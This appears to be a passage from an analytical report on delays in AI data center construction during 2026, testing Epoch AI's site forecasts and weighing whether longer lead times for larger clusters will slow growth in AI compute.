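No full count for 2026 exists yet, because the year isn't over. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same forecast from a firm called Currence. Currence's figures match Sightline's exactly, including the 777 projects and the 5 GW under construction. They almost certainly come from the same dataset, so they don't confirm or update the forecast.

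Other recent figures measure different things. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs predicts only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity will come online. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated in November that the midterm elections had put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Few of those projects were due in 2026.

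Capacity can grow very fast even when many projects are late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that a record of nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, and that Wang expected 2026 to beat it. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 were late, the other half would still be about a third more than came online in 2025.

### Testing Epoch AI's forecasts

Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts for five campuses are easier to check because they name the sites and use a precise milestone, one gigawatt of facility power. All five campuses were funded and under construction, and the forecast dates were only two to eight months away.

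Facility power in the table is Epoch AI's IT power figure for each site multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and by 1.4 for the other two. The latest IT figures are from Epoch AI's list of late November 2026.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | IT power at that time | Latest IT power | Latest facility power | 1 GW of facility power reached | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
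| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 239 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 321 MW | 636 MW | 760 MW | Not on current plans | — |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW | 676 MW | 810 MW | April to July 2027 (projected) | 11 to 14 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | November 2026 (estimate) | 4 |

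None of the five data centers reached a gigawatt by the forecast date, and the median delay was about four months. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have reached a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives October 19 as the date for New Carlisle, later than Epoch's earlier estimates implied.

New Carlisle's two-month delay may not be real. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and if its December figure was too low by that much, the site had already passed a gigawatt of facility power. With an error of that size, the other four sites would still have missed their dates.

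The rate of delay also depends on whether you count sites or capacity. At the end of July, three of the five sites had not passed a gigawatt, though all five should have by then. But together the five had about 4.2 GW of facility power, only 16 percent less than five gigawatts. The actual shortfall was probably somewhat larger, since Epoch AI expected some sites to be well past a gigawatt by that date.

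At Fayetteville, near Atlanta, the main error was about size. Epoch AI, which had called the site a borderline case, now projects no growth beyond 636 MW of IT power (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, 2026). Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them. The last two buildings it counts opened in June. Before that, one of them had its mechanical equipment in place for about four months while construction or commissioning continued.

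Prometheus missed by the most, partly because Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary Meta data centers and one tent at the site in April, after an industry expert said they weren't part of the AI cluster.

Power caused most of the remaining delay. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes twelve tents that looked complete at the end of August but were still waiting for gas plants. At another group of six tents, infrared drone video showed heat coming from only four. Epoch AI once estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May, but it now estimates 419,000. Its latest power estimate, 676 MW, assumes that two gas plants were fully running by November 30, as planning documents had indicated. The last estimate based on images is 471 MW, from August.

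Some of Epoch AI's other forecasts were close. It expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open its first phase in March 2026, and the phase opened between late January and mid-April. It also expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site had nearly 1.5 million by late November. But Epoch AI has pushed back its estimated completion date for the Wisconsin site from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

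### Which steps cause the delays

A step delays a project only if it takes longer than scheduled and the remaining work has to wait for it. Commissioning that takes four months instead of two can therefore delay an opening more than a 29-month wait for a transformer that the developer ordered early.

Counts of missed dates understate how much the grid slows construction. A developer who hears that a connection will take seven years usually builds elsewhere or doesn't announce a date, so the delay isn't counted as a missed date.

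Sightline blames delays on power constraints, grid equipment shortages, local opposition, and permitting and construction problems, but its public summary doesn't give the number of projects each one delayed. The next table shows how many of four assessments name each cause. The assessments are from Sightline, SemiAnalysis, Martucci and the real estate firm CBRE, whose report Vincent (2026) summarizes in *CBRE*. The table ranks the causes by those mentions and by the delays at individual sites, and the ranking is partly a matter of judgment.

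| Rank | Cause | Named by | Delays at individual sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power, including permits for plants, pipelines and lines | 3 of 4 | About a year or more at Project Jupiter, Port Washington and Prometheus |
| 2 | Construction, installation and commissioning | 3 of 4 | Roughly 3 to 5 months at Nebius's New Jersey site, Abilene and Fayetteville |
| 3 | Late electrical or cooling equipment | 3 of 4 | 2 months at Nebius's site |
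| 4 | Local approval of the campus itself | 4 of 4 | Mostly stops projects at an early stage |
| 5 | Chips | 1 of 4 | About half a year for early GB200 racks; a redesign at Denton |
| 6 | Financing | 1 of 4 | No measured delay yet, but a clear risk at Nscale's West Virginia site |

Local approval is mentioned most often as a cause of delay, but it ranks lower here because some of the most damaging permit disputes are about power and are counted there. Project Jupiter's air permit is for its fuel cells, and Port Washington's delayed approval is for its transmission lines. If those cases counted as local approval, it would probably rank second.

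### Hyperscalers and new developers

Wang told Latitude Media that delays are worst among smaller and newer companies. SemiAnalysis's revisions are consistent with this, since it changed its forecast less for hyperscalers' own sites than for leased ones. New developers often leave no time in their schedules for late suppliers or failed tests, so construction and equipment probably cause at least as many of their missed dates as power does. Power may still cause the longest delays. Financing also ranks higher among the causes of delay for new developers than for established companies.

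Hyperscalers can avoid many of these problems because they hold several sites and reserve equipment early. Their remaining problems are mainly power and commissioning, which delayed Meta at Prometheus and Microsoft at Fayetteville. Using their own power plants exposes them to new risks, but a newcomer may struggle more. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* relays anecdotes of developers who damaged their gas turbines and had to ask for help because they had no maintenance expertise. Such repairs could easily delay an opening.

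Experienced developers can miss their dates too. QTS, the established developer that built Fayetteville for Microsoft, publishes the status of its projects. Latitude Media reports that QTS has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and that about a quarter of this was still under construction in February 2026 despite commitments to open by the end of 2025. Amazon and Meta don't publish their timelines this way, so the hyperscalers' better record may be partly due to announcing fewer dates.

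## Whether larger clusters take longer, and what that does to compute growth

xAI built Colossus 1 in a few months, while Meta's much larger Hyperion campus will probably take three years or more. If larger clusters generally take longer, growth in AI computing could slow as clusters get bigger. Yafah Second and Anson Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, made this argument for Epoch AI. Their best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time.

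### From rented chips to new chip factories

The table gives their estimates of how long a single AI lab takes from planning a new model to releasing it. Most of the estimated time is spent getting the computers.

| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
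| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Renting is quick because the cloud company already has the chips. Google Cloud, for example, needed at most three days' notice for a reservation. A lab that needs tens of thousands of chips usually has to buy them, which is slower. Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its research clusters.

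At the other end of the table, upgrading a chip factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for new machines, and then for engineers to install them and get most of the chips to work. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits.

From the first row to the last, investment rises ten-thousandfold and lead time rises by 4 to 5 years, or a little over a year per tenfold increase in investment. Without the new factory, investment rises a thousandfold and lead time by 2 to 3 years, or 8 to 12 months per tenfold increase. Second and Ho's main estimate is a year, but near the end of their post they write that the increase could be 4 months "instead of 8 months".

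Their argument also assumes that investors will fund larger clusters in stages. Colossus 1 cost nearly $10 billion in hardware after its first expansion, so a cluster a thousand times larger might cost $10 trillion, which nobody is likely to risk at once. Second and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see whether the resulting models make money, and then decide on the next increase. If each cluster takes longer to build, investors see the results later and make the next decision later.

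### How much growth would slow

Suppose compute would otherwise grow by *g* factors of ten a year, so each tenfold step takes 1/*g* years. If longer lead times add *k* years to each step, the new growth rate is:

new growth = 1 ÷ (1/*g* + *k*) = *g* ÷ (1 + *kg*)

In 2025, Second and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, *g* is about 0.34 and a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If a tenfold increase took a year longer, or 3.9 years, growth would slow to about 1.8-fold a year.

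Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps. Starting in mid-2025, the formula gives these dates:

| Extra lead time per tenfold step | Yearly growth | $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2-fold | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | 2.0-fold | Mid-2031 |
| 8 months | 1.9-fold | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | 1.8-fold | Second half of 2032 |

Second and Ho give a much later date, around 2035, because they let the delays accumulate. One way to do that is to add one year to the first tenfold step and two years to the next, but this only moves the date to mid-2033. Moving it from 2030 to 2035 requires a delay of more than two and a half years per step. Their date therefore looks too late, even if they are right that each tenfold increase adds a year.

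### Why a delay need not slow growth

Suppose a company opens a new cluster every year, each three times as large as the last, and each takes two years to build. If build times rise to three years and the company keeps the same start dates, every later cluster opens a year late. The company goes one year without opening a cluster, and then its largest cluster triples in size every year as before.

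Growth slows only if lead times keep rising, as Second and Ho expect. Even then, a company can maintain its growth rate by starting each cluster earlier. If each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, the company has to start one every 1.9 years to complete one every 2.9 years. The clusters it starts then have to grow 3.3-fold a year for the clusters it finishes to grow 2.2-fold.

Starting early means making larger bets. In the example with two-year builds, the company commits to a cluster nine times as large as the one it has just opened. With three-year builds, it commits to one 27 times as large. The main question is whether investors will pay for the next cluster before they know how the last one turned out.

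So far, many AI companies and lenders have committed to new capacity before earlier projects were finished or revenue had grown. OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus in August 2026, when its 1.2 GW campus at Abilene was still unfinished. Lenders committed much of the money for Anthropic's buildout before its revenue rose sharply. But a lease doesn't guarantee that anyone will finance the construction, and the market strain in October showed that investors can become more cautious.

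SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is building at several sites at once. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that it had 3.6 GW under construction in early November. SpaceX wants to add about 13 GW in 2027, and SemiAnalysis had identified sites for more than 9 GW of that. The power supply is less certain, because SemiAnalysis could find only a little over 8 GW and SpaceX often looks for power after construction has begun.

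Opening a campus in phases also shortens the wait for investors who do want to see results. Abilene's first building was running after about 16 months, while the whole campus took about 29. More buildings of the same size would have delayed the full campus but not the first building.

### Comparing small and large clusters

The two Colossus sites are a useful comparison because the same company built both with similar methods. By Musk's count, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents after four months. Colossus 2 had 1.11 million about 15.5 months after crews began clearing land, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 therefore took 11 or 12 months longer to reach eleven times as much compute, which is close to Second and Ho's estimate.

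However, two clusters are not much evidence, and the two counts start from different events. SpaceX also seems to be getting faster. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that one new building at Colossus 2 took about five months to build, and they expect another, on newly bought land in Mississippi, to take about four. These figures cover only construction, but they suggest that a company can keep adding to a very large site without each addition taking longer.

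Hyperion's projected schedule has also shortened. In 2025, Second and Ho cited an expected completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for more than 1.5 GW, a lead time of 4 to 5 years. Epoch AI now expects the campus to have 1.6 GW of IT power in 2028. Hyperion hasn't opened yet, so that date could slip.

How long a site takes to build therefore depends less on its size than on how its owner builds it. A full campus usually takes longer than one building, and a new power plant can add years, but an experienced company can put up many buildings at once.

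### The record for the largest site

If longer lead times were already slowing growth, the size of the largest site should be rising more slowly. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records since August 2024 and found that size was growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. The next table compares that trend with the main records, including two later estimates for Colossus 2, but leaves out Meta's Prometheus because Epoch AI has since cut its estimates for that site.

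| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 640,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 840,000 |
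| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,450,000 |

Growth was probably no faster before 2024. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, or 2.7-fold for systems owned by companies. They measured speed on a different number format and looked at the ten largest systems, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The recent rate is also uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. These figures show no sign of a slowdown and only weak evidence that growth has sped up.

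In June, Epoch AI projected a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. At the time, it expected Colossus 2 to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By late November its estimate was a third higher, which put the site almost exactly on the trend. Epoch AI's list still had the June figure at the start of November, so the expansion may have opened some months before the estimate changed.

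In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.82 million in the first quarter of 2027, only slightly below the trend. That projection probably leaves out the building on the newly bought land in Mississippi. Any pause is therefore likely to be shorter than Epoch AI expected in June.

The largest site could still fall behind the trend later in 2027. The trend reaches 3.9 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, when the largest site in the June projections, the Goodnight campus for Google DeepMind, would have about 2 million. Epoch AI expected the record to return to the trend with 3.5 million at QTS's Cedar Rapids campus in November and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028. Both figures are within the trend's margin of error, but 23 and 30 percent below its central line.

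Cedar Rapids may already be late. It was due to have about 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, but at the end of that month it wasn't among the five largest sites listed by Epoch AI, even though the fifth had only 769,000.

Forecasts like these tend to miss sites that companies build quickly. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a site built in five months can't appear in a forecast made a year before it opens. The forecasts may therefore show a slowdown that never happens.

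### Power grows more slowly than compute

A cluster with ten times the compute doesn't need ten times the power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the largest site's IT power at ten months, compared with seven for compute. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in about 23 months while power grows fivefold. Construction time depends mainly on power and buildings, so better chips let companies increase compute with less extra construction.

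Plans for 2028 suggest slower growth in power. If the largest site's IT power kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, it would reach about 4.2 GW by the middle of the second quarter of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW. A site that nobody has started yet could still be larger, but it would need to get power unusually quickly.

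### A lab can grow without a larger site

Second and Ho's argument is mainly about a lab's total compute, which can grow even if no single site does. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Abilene provided about 15 percent of that. A lab that needs twice as much compute can rent two campuses of the same size and have companies build them at the same time, with roughly the same lead time as for one.

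A lab can also rent computers that are already running, as Anthropic did at the Colossus sites. The five leading labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while chipmakers had sold about 20 million. The labs could therefore roughly triple their compute by taking over existing chips if the other users gave them up, but renting at that scale would no longer be quick or cheap.

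Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to more than 1.7 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. Both rates are higher than the 2.2-fold a year that Second and Ho assumed.

If compute grew 3-fold a year, an extra year of delay for each tenfold increase would reduce growth to 2.1-fold a year. Compute worth $15 billion in mid-2025 would then reach $1 trillion in early 2031, only a few months later than with 2.2-fold growth and no extra delay. The assumed growth rate therefore matters as much as the lead time.

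It is too early to say that Second and Ho were wrong. Companies decided in 2024 and 2025 to build much of the capacity that opened in 2026. If lead times are now two or three years, any resulting slowdown might not appear until 2028.

### Training runs can grow faster still

The compute for a training run depends on the number and speed of the chips, how efficiently they are used, and how long the run lasts. A lab can therefore train a larger model without building a new cluster, either by training for longer or by using more of the chips it already has.

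From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, according to Pilz and colleagues. Runs could therefore grow a lot before companies needed larger sites. Companies have since had more reason to use a whole site for one training run, but many campuses also serve users or run several experiments at once.

The size of the system available for a single training run has grown about as fast as the largest site. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the planned Abilene campus of 2026, and estimates a 160-fold increase in raw computing speed, or about 3.55-fold a year. The estimate treats all of Abilene as one training system, which it may not be.

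Second and Ho expected training compute to keep growing 5-fold a year for another one or two years, even if a lab's total compute grew more slowly. Suppose the largest run uses 10 percent of a lab's compute and the total grows 1.8-fold a year. For the run to grow 5-fold a year, its share has to grow 2.8-fold a year. If the lab needs half its compute to serve users, the run reaches the limit of the other half in about 19 months. After that, training runs can grow no faster than the lab's total compute, unless they last longer or the lab serves fewer users.

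### Chip factories are harder to work around

A lab can avoid a slow construction project by using more sites, but they all need chips from the same few factories. In Second and Ho's table, new factories become necessary when one lab invests about $300 billion. Because labs share the factories, the whole industry's spending matters more than any one lab's. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

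Chipmakers can also start building factories early, but they have to guess demand four or five years ahead. Nvidia's suppliers already can't support as much growth as its customers want. If that continues, compute will grow only as fast as chip production, however quickly companies can build data centers. An individual lab could still grow faster by outbidding other buyers.

A lasting slowdown in compute growth could substantially delay AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Using OpenAI's compute projection, it forecasts that agents will complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the past trend suggests. The forecast assumes that progress depends heavily on compute and that AI doesn't rapidly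 improve its own software without more compute.
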